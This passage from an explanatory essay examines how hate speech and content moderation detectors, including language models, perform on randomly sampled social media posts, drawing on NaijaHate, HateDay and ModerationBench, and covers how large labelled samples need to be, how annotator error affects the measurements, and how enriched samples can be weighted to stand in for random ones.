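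The team trained detectors on the combined keyword and active-learning samples, holding out a tenth for testing. About 28% of the held-out tweets were hateful. The table gives average precision for selected detectors. The held-out score for the classifier trained on American data comes from its own dataset instead.

| Detector | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 detectors trained on NaijaHate | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
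| NaijaXLM-T | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| mDeBERTaV3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| XLM-T trained on American posts | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Perspective API | – | 0.60 | 0.043 |
| GPT-3.5 without training examples | – | 0.60 | 0.031 |
| Ranking at random | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.0016 |

NaijaXLM-T is a multilingual language model that the team trained further on Nigerian tweets before training it on labeled data. BERTweet, a model built from English tweets, scored about the same as NaijaXLM-T on all three test sets. Even for these two models, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50% on the random sample, where NaijaXLM-T's best F1 was 0.395.

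One of the 13 detectors, mDeBERTaV3, evidently learned nothing, since its scores are almost exactly those of a random ranking on all three sets. The differences between its scores show how much average precision can change when skill does not. The other 12 detectors average 0.77, 0.85 and 0.23 on the three sets.

The off-the-shelf detectors did far worse than those trained on Nigerian data. Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both got 0.60 on the top-scored sample, where a random ranking would get 0.50. The American-trained classifier gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting because one of its words is spelled like an English antisemitic slur.

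A detector with low average precision can still be useful at a strict threshold. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a field experiment that used the NaijaHate classifier to find users who spread ethnic hate. Users qualified if they had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for having an ethnic target. The researchers checked 50 qualifying users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. Requiring two posts probably helped, since two false alarms about one person are less likely than one. The check did not measure how many hateful users the method missed.

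### HateDay

In HateDay, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, Tonneau and colleagues tested existing detectors without further training. They used up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers for each language or country as of August 2024, the Perspective API's score for attacks on identity, and two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. These language models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the scores describe what was freely available two years ago.

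The HateDay team ran every detector on three kinds of test set: a sample from all the academic hate speech datasets they could combine for each language or country, HateCheck in the six languages that have a version, and HateDay's 240,000 random tweets. Averaged over all detectors and places, average precision was 0.40 on the academic data, 0.87 on HateCheck and 0.094 on the random tweets. The HateCheck score is less impressive than it looks because 69% of the examples in the English version are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 0.69.

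Perspective was the best detector in most places. Its average precision by language was as follows:

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| German | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Portuguese | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Indonesian | 0.66 | – | 0.11 |
| English | 0.53 or 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Arabic | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
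| Turkish (not officially supported) | 0.31 | – | 0.07 |

On random tweets, the best detectors averaged 0.23 for the five European languages and 0.09 for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French and Spanish account for most of that gap. English has the most labelled data, but its best detector scored no better than those for Arabic or Indonesian.

Across all 12 places, Perspective averaged 0.18 on the random tweets, Llama 3.1 0.047 and Aya 23 0.043. The language models may have done worse partly because the team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This method allows only four scores, so a model could not rank the many tweets that tied. The prompt also gave no definition of hate speech, although the annotators worked from long guidelines.

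### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

NaijaHate names the rarity of hate as a possible reason for the drop in scores but does not calculate its effect. Two of the paper's other results allow a rough calculation. The best detectors found up to 60% of the hateful tweets in the random sample among the 1% of tweets they scored highest, and 76% among the top 10%.

In a random sample of 100,000 tweets, of which 160 are hateful, the detector's top 1,000 contain 96 hateful tweets and 904 harmless ones, so precision is 9.6%. Recall is 60%, and the false positive rate is 904 of 99,840, or 0.9%. If the detector made mistakes at the same rates on the held-out data, where 28% of tweets are hateful, it would correctly flag 16,800 of every 100,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 650, for a precision of 96%.

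Repeating this along the whole curve gives an estimate of average precision. A curve through the two published points and a third inferred from the best F1 implies an average precision between 0.83 and 0.91 at a base rate of 28%. NaijaXLM-T scored 0.83 on the held-out data, so rarity alone is enough to explain its entire fall to 0.34. The estimate is rough, partly because the random sample contains only about 50 hateful tweets.

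The same calculation can be made for English in HateDay, which reports that in most places the top 1% of tweets contained 20% to 40% of the hate and the top 10% contained 70% to 90%. Even at the low end of both ranges, Perspective's error rates on random English tweets would give an average precision of about 0.72 in a set that is 31% hateful, the share HateDay reports for English hate speech datasets. That is higher than Perspective's measured score on the academic data, which was 0.53 or 0.59.

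After adjusting for how rare hate is, the academic posts look harder to classify than the random ones. This is clear in French even without the adjustment, because Perspective's average precision barely changed between the academic data and the random tweets, although less than 2% of the random tweets were hateful. A detector can only keep its score when hate is that much rarer if it makes far fewer mistakes on the harmless posts, the hateful posts, or both.

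One likely reason is that keyword searches fill the harmless class with swearing and slurs. Labels probably matter too, because the academic sets combine datasets whose creators defined hate differently, and no detector can match every definition.

Detectors may have both lower recall and a lower false positive rate on random tweets. In NaijaHate, almost 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the search keywords, against 7.5% in the keyword sample, and hate without familiar words is generally harder to find. Average precision combines the effects of recall and the false positive rate, so how much each changed is unclear from the published scores. Removing hateful posts at random from the academic data until only 0.4% remained, and then scoring the detectors again, would isolate the effect of rarity. Reporting recall and the false positive rate on each test set would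 also separate it from the other changes.

### What kinds of post cause the errors?

Rarity cannot explain why two detectors score differently on the same tweets. NaijaHate trained copies of one model, XLM-T, on different datasets and tested them all on the random sample. The copy trained on the paper's own dataset scored 0.225, two trained on other Nigerian datasets scored 0.033 and 0.019, and one trained on American posts scored 0.006. One of the other Nigerian datasets covers only hate against Fulani herdsmen, so a model trained on it had little chance of recognising hate against women.

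The variety of the training data mattered too. Tonneau and colleagues cut the keyword and active-learning samples to the same size and share of hateful tweets, then trained separate models on each. Models trained on the more varied active-learning tweets consistently did better on random tweets.

#### Offensive tweets

To see which non-hateful tweets reduce precision most, the HateDay team examined the 50 tweets, out of 20,000, that the best detector for each language or country scored highest. On average, 32.3% of these were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets outnumbered hateful ones in the Arabic, English and Portuguese samples and in those from the United States and Kenya.

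Detectors lose precision on random samples partly because hate is rarer there relative to insults. The NaijaHate keyword sample has about one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones, while the random sample has ten offensive tweets for every hateful one. A detector that is only moderately good at telling a general insult from an attack on a group can look precise on the keyword sample, but it will flag more insults than hate in the random sample. The overall base rate understates the problem because precision here depends on how many insults there are for each hateful tweet.

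Many of the neutral tweets near the top quoted or mentioned hate speech, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Some would have been hateful with a few letters changed, and others were replies that nobody could judge without the tweet they answered.

#### Missed targets

Among the hateful tweets that the best detector left out of its top 1%, hate against political groups was overrepresented in 10 of the 12 places, and hate against a gender in 7. Hate based on religion was underrepresented in 10 places and hate based on race in 8. Tweets that only some of the annotators had called hateful were also more common among the missed tweets.

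Academic datasets may be one cause. For each place, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets of hate in existing datasets with those in random tweets. Political hate was more common in the random tweets than in the datasets in two-thirds of places. The best detector's average precision was higher where the two sets of targets matched more closely (correlation 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance (−0.47). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets may matter more than collecting more data.

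That is plausible, but with only 12 places, a third factor such as the base rate could produce much of the correlation. This table lists the share of hateful tweets and the best average precision in HateDay and in its 2026 follow-up, which used Twitter's narrower definition.

| Place or language | HateDay: hateful | HateDay: best score | Follow-up: hateful | Follow-up: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
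| India | 1.7% | 0.43 | 0.56% | 0.28 |
| German | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.17% | 0.07 |
| English | 0.4% | 0.10 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.11 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.31 | 0.17% | 0.05 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.09 | 0.20% | 0.10 |

Apart from Nigeria, the HateDay scores closely follow the base rate. HateDay cites India as a place where datasets match the real targets well, but India also has the most hate, which alone would raise its score. The paper mentions that hate is rarer in English and American tweets only to explain why those estimates are less certain. The base rate does not explain every score, though. In the follow-up, Portuguese had the lowest share of hate, 0.11%, but one of the better scores, 0.21.

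In HateDay, the classifier from the NaijaHate project scored 0.31 on Nigerian tweets, close to its 0.34 in the earlier study. HateDay suggests that it did well because the new labelling instructions were based partly on those used for its training data. In the follow-up, the team tested the same classifier on tweets from the same day, and no detector, including this one, scored above 0.05. The fall in the base rate from 0.3% to 0.17% is too small to account for this. The new labels may matter more, and chance may also play a part, since each sample had only around 50 hateful tweets.

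### Newer language models

Current detectors still score high on benchmarks. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) reports an average F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 for commercial moderation services on four benchmarks, and 0.81 for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Few studies test recent language models at natural base rates, but two from 2026 do.

The follow-up to HateDay, by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), added OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered only yes or no. It therefore had one precision and one recall per language and no average precision. It reached high recall only at very low precision. Among the detectors that give scores, Perspective was the best everywhere except the United States, with an average precision between 0.02 in Turkish and 0.31 in French. Even so, these detectors placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores.

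GPT-5.1's low precision may be partly due to its prompt, which covered attacks based on age, caste, disability or serious disease, as well as "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The annotators used a narrower definition, which required a direct attack on a protected group or the promotion of violence against it. A model that followed the prompt would have flagged tweets that the annotators labelled harmless. When only three tweets in a thousand are hateful, a small difference in definition can greatly reduce precision.

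#### ModerationBench

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on Bluesky, a social network whose posts are publicly available as a stream. The tests covered every kind of content that Bluesky labels, including pornography, graphic images, threats, rudeness and intolerance. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts. One is a random sample, in which 2.7% of posts broke the rules according to the researchers' own labels. Another contains posts that Bluesky's moderation system had flagged, drawn evenly from nine categories. A third contains unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones, and the last contains posts from verified organisations, none of which broke the rules.

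The models received the posts' text and images along with the full moderation policy. Google's Gemini 3.5 had the best F1 on the random posts. Its results on three of the sets are below, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Posts that break the rules | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 67% | 1.3% |
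| Similar to flagged posts | 34.6% | 80% | 87% | 12% |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 88% | 97% | 68% |

Recall was 67% on the random posts and 97% on the flagged ones. If the sets differed only in how rare violations were, recall and the false positive rate would be the same in every row. The random figure is based on few posts, apparently 16 found out of 24, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%, still well below 97%. Bluesky's system had already caught the posts in the flagged set, so they probably included fewer of the subtle violations that are hard for every system to detect.

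The false positive rate changed even more, because the harmless posts in the flagged set are all ones that Bluesky had flagged by mistake. Gemini 3.5 repeated about two-thirds of those mistakes. A researcher who put the model's error rates from the flagged set into the precision formula, with the correct base rate of 2.7%, would predict a precision of 4% on random posts, but the measured precision was 55%. Correcting for the base rate does not help when the harmless posts in the test set are so unlike ordinary ones.

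The flagged set is also useless for ranking the models:

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
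| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flag everything | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

Flagging every post in that set gives an F1 of 0.91, so the leading models' 0.92 is almost no evidence of skill. On the random posts, the same models score between 0.41 and 0.60. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged none of the random posts but found only three of the violating ones.

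When the models received only the names and descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged many more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. GPT-5.1's prompt in the HateDay follow-up was about a page long, so longer instructions that matched the annotators' definition might have improved its precision.

These scores look much better than those for hate speech on Twitter, but Majumdar and colleagues were detecting a broader and more common target. Violations made up 2.7% of their random posts, about nine times the average share of hate on Twitter in the follow-up. If Gemini 3.5 had the same recall and false positive rate on a target as rare as hate on Twitter, its precision would be about 13%. Pornography is probably also easier to recognise than hate, but the random sample has too few violating posts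 to measure how the models did on each category.

### Classifiers for chatbot conversations

Llama Guard and Shieldstral are smaller models that developers use to screen chatbot inputs and replies. Majumdar and colleagues found that both performed worse than the general-purpose models they were built from. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its instructions and 0.14 with its own built-in categories, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4. Shieldstral flagged 34% of random posts. However, neither model was designed mainly for social media posts.

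Tests on chatbot material use benchmarks or selected cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that the older Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items in its benchmark and that ShieldGemma, a similar model, missed 50.2%. Miss rates depend on which harmful items the benchmark's creators chose, though not on the base rate.

*ExpGuard* (2026), which covers questions about finance, medicine and law, gives more useful figures because it sets each model's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless items. At that threshold, Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of harmful prompts and 48.1% of harmful responses. Readers can use these rates to calculate precision at any base rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. This assumes that the benchmark's harmless prompts are as hard to classify as ordinary ones, and the Bluesky results show how badly that assumption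 can fail.

*RealHarm* (2025) tests ten moderation systems on documented failures of deployed chatbots. These failures are not a random sample of chatbot traffic, because someone had to notice and report each one. None of the three studies measures precision on randomly sampled conversations.

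## How large must a random test sample be?

Gemini 3.5's recall on random Bluesky posts was very uncertain because the sample of 1,000 apparently contained only 24 posts that broke the rules. Adding harmless posts would not have helped, since the uncertainty of recall depends on the number of abusive posts in the sample.

If a detector finds a share R of the n abusive posts in a random sample, the usual 95% interval for its true recall is

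R ± 1.96 × √(R × (1 − R) / n)

The margin is widest when R is 50%, where it equals 0.98 / √n. The table gives it for five random samples.

| Random sample | Posts | Abusive posts | Margin for a recall near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateDay, Kenya | 20,000 | 31 | ±18 points |
| NaijaHate | 30,000 | 49 | ±14 points |
| Tweets to footballers | 2,976 | 103 | ±10 points |
| HateDay, India | 20,000 | 430 | ±5 points |
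| 2026 follow-up, eight languages | 240,000 | 706 | ±4 points |

The footballers' sample is a tenth the size of NaijaHate's but gives a better estimate of recall, because abuse was about 20 times as common in that stream. The number of abusive posts in the Indian sample is uncertain, because Tonneau and colleagues report 430 but their published rate of 1.7% implies about 340. With either count, the margin of error on recall is about ±5 points.

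These margins affect some of the main published results. The best NaijaHate detectors placed up to 60% of hateful tweets, about 29 of 49, in the top 1% of scores. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 72%.

The simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a detector found all 49 hateful tweets, it would give a margin of zero, as if recall were certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. For k abusive posts found out of n, it runs between the two values of

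(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) / n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For 49 out of 49, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. The same formula works for base rates, where k is the number of abusive posts and n is the size of the whole sample. NaijaHate's sample of 30,000 tweets contained 49 hateful ones, which puts the base rate between 0.12% and 0.22%.

### Planning a sample

Rearranging the first formula gives the number of abusive posts needed for a chosen margin, which is 0.96 divided by the margin squared. For ±5 points, that is 0.96 / 0.0025, or about 384. Dividing by the base rate gives the number of random posts to label.

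| Margin for a recall near 50% | Abusive posts needed | Random posts at 0.16% | Random posts at 0.29% | Random posts at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 60,000 | 33,000 | 14,000 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 240,000 | 132,000 | 55,000 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 667,000 | 368,000 | 152,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many posts. Fewer are needed when recall is high, and at 90% recall about 138 abusive posts are enough for a margin of ±5 points. Measuring recall separately for each target of hate takes many more posts. If 0.16% of posts are hateful and a fifth of those target women, measuring recall on hate against women to within 5 points takes 1.2 million random posts.

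To use the table, the team must also know the base rate in advance. A small pilot would give only a rough estimate of it, because 5,000 posts at 0.16% would contain about eight hateful ones, and could easily contain four or thirteen. A safer plan is to decide how many abusive posts are needed and label random posts until the annotators have found that many.

### Intervals in the published studies

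Average precision has no such simple formula, so NaijaHate and HateDay use the bootstrap. This method randomly draws posts from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

In HateDay, Perspective's average precision was 0.09 ± 0.06 in Kenya and 0.43 ± 0.06 in India. The margins are equal, but the Kenyan score could be anything from 0.03 to 0.15, a fivefold range. Perspective's scores for French (0.38 ± 0.06) and Spanish (0.34 ± 0.06) are clearly higher than for Turkish (0.07 ± 0.04). Its scores for Portuguese (0.15 ± 0.07) and Indonesian (0.11 ± 0.06) are too close to rank.

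Some of the published margins look too narrow. Tonneau and colleagues report 0.340 ± 0.044 for BERTweet on NaijaHate's random tweets. This margin is smaller than India's, even though the sample has at most a seventh as many hateful tweets. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of positives, so 49 hateful tweets should give a margin nearer ±0.15. One possible reason is that each NaijaHate score is an average over ten training runs. Treating the runs as independent tests would divide the margin by about three, but they aren't independent because all ten used the same 49 hateful tweets.

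HateDay has similarly odd margins. The Nigerian classifier scores 0.31 ± 0.01 on a sample with about 60 hateful tweets, while Perspective's margin on the same tweets is ±0.07.

The main NaijaHate result holds even with a margin of ±0.15, because the off-the-shelf detectors scored below 0.05. That margin is too wide to rank the best four models, whose scores ranged only from 0.30 to 0.34.

Two detectors tested on the same posts are easier to tell apart than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because both face the same hard cases and only the posts on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose one detector finds 30 of the 49 hateful tweets and another finds 25, with seven found only by the first and two only by the second. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so this ten-point gap in recall is weak evidence that the first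 is better.

No interval can allow for kinds of abuse that are missing from the sample. If none of the 49 tweets attacks disabled people, every bootstrap sample will lack such attacks too.

### Why precision needs fewer labels

A team can measure precision by labelling only flagged posts. It can run the detector on millions of unlabelled posts, draw 384 at random from those the detector flags, and have people label them. The margin of error is then at most ±5 points, however rare the abuse is. The field experiment that used the NaijaHate classifier took this approach. About 80% of the 50 users checked had been correctly selected, which gives an interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

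Recall is harder to estimate because the missed posts are scattered among the unflagged ones. In NaijaHate, if a detector flags 1% of tweets and finds 60% of the hate, the hate it misses makes up 0.064% of all tweets. An annotator would have to read about 1,500 unflagged tweets, on average, to find one missed hateful tweet.

Nor can a team work out recall from precision alone. Tonneau and colleagues use the identity

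share of posts flagged = recall × base rate / precision

The team can count the flagged share without labelling and measure precision with few labels, but it still needs the base rate to calculate recall. If the base rate could be anywhere between 0.12% and 0.22%, the highest possible recall is nearly twice the lowest. The next section describes ways to reduce the labelling.

### When annotators make mistakes

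The margins so far hold only if every label is right. But annotators sometimes flag harmless posts by mistake, and when abuse is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases, just as a detector's false alarms can.

Suppose three annotators each mistake 2.6% of harmless posts for hate, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The chance that at least two of them mislabel the same harmless post is 3 × 0.026² × 0.974 + 0.026³, or 0.2%. In 100,000 posts with a base rate of 0.16%, 160 posts are hateful, and the majority would wrongly label about 199 harmless posts as hateful. Even if the annotators recognise all 160 hateful posts, 55% of the "hateful" labels would be wrong.

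| Each annotator's error rate on harmless posts | Harmless posts labelled hateful by the majority, per 100,000 | Share of "hateful" labels that are wrong | The same share with one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 4% | 76% |
| 1% | 30 | 16% | 86% |
| 2% | 118 | 42% | 93% |
| 2.6% | 199 | 55% | 94% |

With such labels, even a perfect detector would have a measured recall of just 45%, because it would flag only the 160 truly hateful posts, while 359 posts in the test set would be labelled hateful.

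The measured base rate limits how common these errors can be. NaijaHate's annotators labelled only 0.16% of random tweets as hateful, so their majority vote cannot have mislabelled much more than 0.16% of the harmless ones, even if all 49 hateful labels were wrong. If the annotators made errors independently, each mislabelled at most about 2.3% of harmless tweets. But an error rate of 1% also fits the data, and would make about nine of the 49 labels wrong.

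It is generous to assume that annotators err independently, because some posts confuse everyone. Suppose a tenth of harmless posts are confusing, such as quotations of slurs or replies without their context. If each annotator mislabels 26% of these and none of the other harmless posts, the average error rate is still 2.6%. But the majority now mislabels 1.7% of all harmless posts, eight times as many as with independent errors. That is about ten times the share of random tweets that NaijaHate's annotators labelled hateful, so they must have mislabelled harmless tweets considerably less often than this.

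#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true base rate = (m − f) / (a − f)

Here m is the share of posts labelled hateful, a is the share of truly hateful posts that the annotators recognise, and f is the share of harmless posts that they mislabel. In the example, m is 0.36%, a is 100% and f is 0.2%, and the formula gives the true share of hateful posts, 0.16%.

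The correction depends heavily on f when abuse is rare. Assuming an f of 0.1% would give the team a base rate of 0.26%, assuming 0.3% would give 0.06%, and assuming 0.4% would give a negative rate. To measure an f of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points, the team would need about 31,000 harmless posts with trustworthy labels, more than NaijaHate's whole random sample.

The formula can also correct a detector's counts, with the detector's recall as a and its false positive rate as f. The Wikipedia detector flagged 0.5% of registered users' comments and 3.1% of anonymous users' comments. Using its overall recall of 63% and false positive rate of 0.34% gives corrected shares of 0.26% and 4.4%, which raises the ratio between the groups from about 6 to 17. But if the false positive rate for registered users were 0.2%, their corrected share would be 0.48%.

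The correction adjusts only the total and does not identify which labels are wrong, so it cannot fix a detector's measured recall, but a second review of the doubtful posts can. In the 2026 follow-up to HateDay, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. If each of three annotators independently marks 1% of harmless posts, that means reviewing about 900 of 30,000 tweets. This removes many false labels for little work, but it misses hate that all three annotators overlooked, and the result depends on one person's judgement.

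#### Disagreement about rare posts

Published agreement figures are a poor measure of agreement on hateful posts. In HateDay, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, but most of the tweets are plainly harmless. If the Kenyan annotators had disagreed about all 31 hateful tweets in their sample, its agreement rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

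The HateDay team trained its annotators on 100 posts at a time until Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached 0.7. The training posts came from existing hate speech datasets, where hate is far more common than in the random tweets the annotators labeled afterward. An alpha of 0.7 in training therefore does not show that they agreed as well about the rare hateful tweets in the random sample.

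NaijaHate reports 90% agreement and an alpha of 0.7, but these figures pool the random sample with the enriched ones. Tonneau and colleagues dropped 95 of 2,500 active-learning tweets (3.8%) because all three annotators chose different labels, but only one of 30,000 random tweets. Annotators disagree most where abuse and near-abuse are common, and a random sample contains few such posts.

Annotator disagreement also affects recall, because the best detectors tested on HateDay missed hateful tweets more often when annotators had disagreed about them. Either those tweets are subtle or some of their labels are wrong, and recall alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reporting recall separately for unanimous and split decisions would at least show how much the result depends on disputed labels.

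Labeling more posts does not reduce errors that the annotators share. HateDay had three annotators for each language or country. All three for Spanish were from Mexico, and all three for German were German men. If the annotators for a language all miss the same kind of hate speech, labeling ten times as many posts will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

### Cost and exposure

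At a base rate of 0.16%, a margin of ±5 points requires a sample of 240,000 posts. With three annotators per post, that means 720,000 judgements, as many as HateDay required for all 12 of its samples. HateDay's annotators earned between $5 and $24 an hour, depending on their country, education and experience, and NaijaHate's earned $12. At $12 an hour and ten seconds a judgement, the work would take 2,000 hours and cost $24,000. At the crowdsourcing price of 52 cents a tweet, it would cost about $125,000. HateDay and NaijaHate both report that their budgets prevented further labelling.

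A large random sample is also monotonous to annotate. At NaijaHate's rates, 240,000 random tweets would contain 384 hateful tweets and about 3,800 offensive ones. An annotator who sees one hateful tweet in about 600 may stop expecting any and miss some. Exposure to hate is not a special drawback of random sampling, because an enriched sample with the same 384 hateful tweets would expose annotators to as much of it, in far fewer hours.

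### Access to platform data

Researchers also need a population to sample from, and this has become harder to get on most large platforms. HateDay relies on a nearly complete record of one day in 2022, and NaijaHate on timelines downloaded through Twitter's API. Twitter withdrew free academic access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X now charges high fees, and TikTok's research API is incomplete and full of bugs (Goanta and Iamnitchi 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

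The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets the researchers and requests non-public data on their behalf.

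The first route suits random sampling better, but only if the platform lets researchers draw posts at random or download everything from a given period. An interface that requires a search term can only provide a keyword sample.

X is the main test of this route. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems and gave it six months, with an independent audit, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The deadline is in January 2027. The Commission accepted the plan although the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found it inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). Reddit joined the list of very large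 platforms in August 2026 and has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

The vetted route could in principle supply view counts or posts that moderators have removed, but it has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

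Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, and the Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026. It failed five of the seven criteria, in part because they had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames they wanted. A team requesting a large random sample would also have to justify its request, and a sample-size calculation is an obvious way to do so.

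Both routes are limited to research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of Nigerian or Kenyan tweets would probably not qualify. Anyone can still draw a random sample from Wikipedia or Bluesky. The Twitter base rates in HateDay and its follow-up come from a single day, five weeks before Elon Musk bought the company, and outside researchers cannot easily check whether those rates still hold.

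## How can an enriched sample stand in for a random one?

When 0.29% of posts are hateful, measuring recall to within five points can take more than 100,000 random posts. An enriched sample can be far smaller and still give figures for the real stream if the team knows how the sample differs from the stream. Researchers correct for the difference by weighting each post, by recomputing precision for the stream's base rate, or by mixing abusive posts with harmless ones until abuse is as rare as it is in the stream.

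### Weighting each post

If a team labels one in ten posts of a given kind, each labelled post stands for ten. Its weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the sample. Survey statisticians have weighted samples this way since the 1940s.

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 posts in a collection of 1,000,000. The team labels a random 1,000 of the flagged posts and a random 2,000 of the others.

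| | Posts | Labelled | Hateful among these | Weight | Estimated hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 495 | 990 |

Weighted recall is 2,000 of 2,990, or 67%. Without the weights, the detector seems to have found 200 of 202 hateful posts, a recall of 99%. Precision is 20% either way, because every flagged post has the same weight.

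The 67% recall estimate depends on a count of two missed posts. The exact 95% interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2. The detector may therefore have missed between 120 and 3,580 hateful posts, so its recall could be between 36% and 94%.

Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, studied this design to monitor the classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail into categories such as travel and finance. Let a be the share of flagged posts that are hateful, b the same share among unflagged posts, n₁ and n₀ the numbers labelled in each group, and r the recall. Their formula for the 95% margin on recall is then

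margin = 1.96 × r(1 − r) × √((1 − a) / (n₁a) + (1 − b) / (n₀b))

In the example, the flagged posts contribute 0.004 to the sum under the root and the unflagged posts contribute 0.5. The margin on recall is ±31 points, which is only approximate because the formula is reliable only with at least five or ten posts of each kind. A random sample of 3,000 posts would give the same margin. The extra labels on flagged posts narrowed the margin on precision from about ±14 points to ±2.5, but did not narrow the margin on recall.

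Shang and colleagues also worked out how best to divide the labels between flagged and unflagged items when measuring recall. Here, that means labeling about 180 flagged posts and 2,820 unflagged ones, which only brings the margin down to ±27 points. The method did better at Yahoo, where the two rare categories they examined each made up about 5% of the mail. For one of them, 4,605 labels gave a margin of ±5 points, while a random sample would have needed about 7,700. In the hate speech example, the same margin would take 85,000 labels, compared with 114,000 for a random sample.

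#### Splitting the unflagged posts by score

A detector usually gives every post a score, so the team can divide the unflagged posts into bands by score and label each band at a different rate. Suppose 700 of the 990 missed posts are among the 90,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the other 290 are spread across the remaining 900,000. The top tenth of scores then contains 90% of the hateful posts, which is the upper end of what HateDay found for its best detectors. The table shows typical results, with exact intervals for each band.

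| Unflagged posts labelled | Hateful posts found | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from all 990,000 | 2 | 67% | 36% to 94% |
| 1,000 from the upper band, 1,000 from the lower | 8 and 0 | 74% | 33% to 87% |
| 10,000 from all 990,000 | 10 | 67% | 52% to 81% |
| 3,300 from the upper band, 6,700 from the lower | 26 and 2 | 67% | 53% to 76% |

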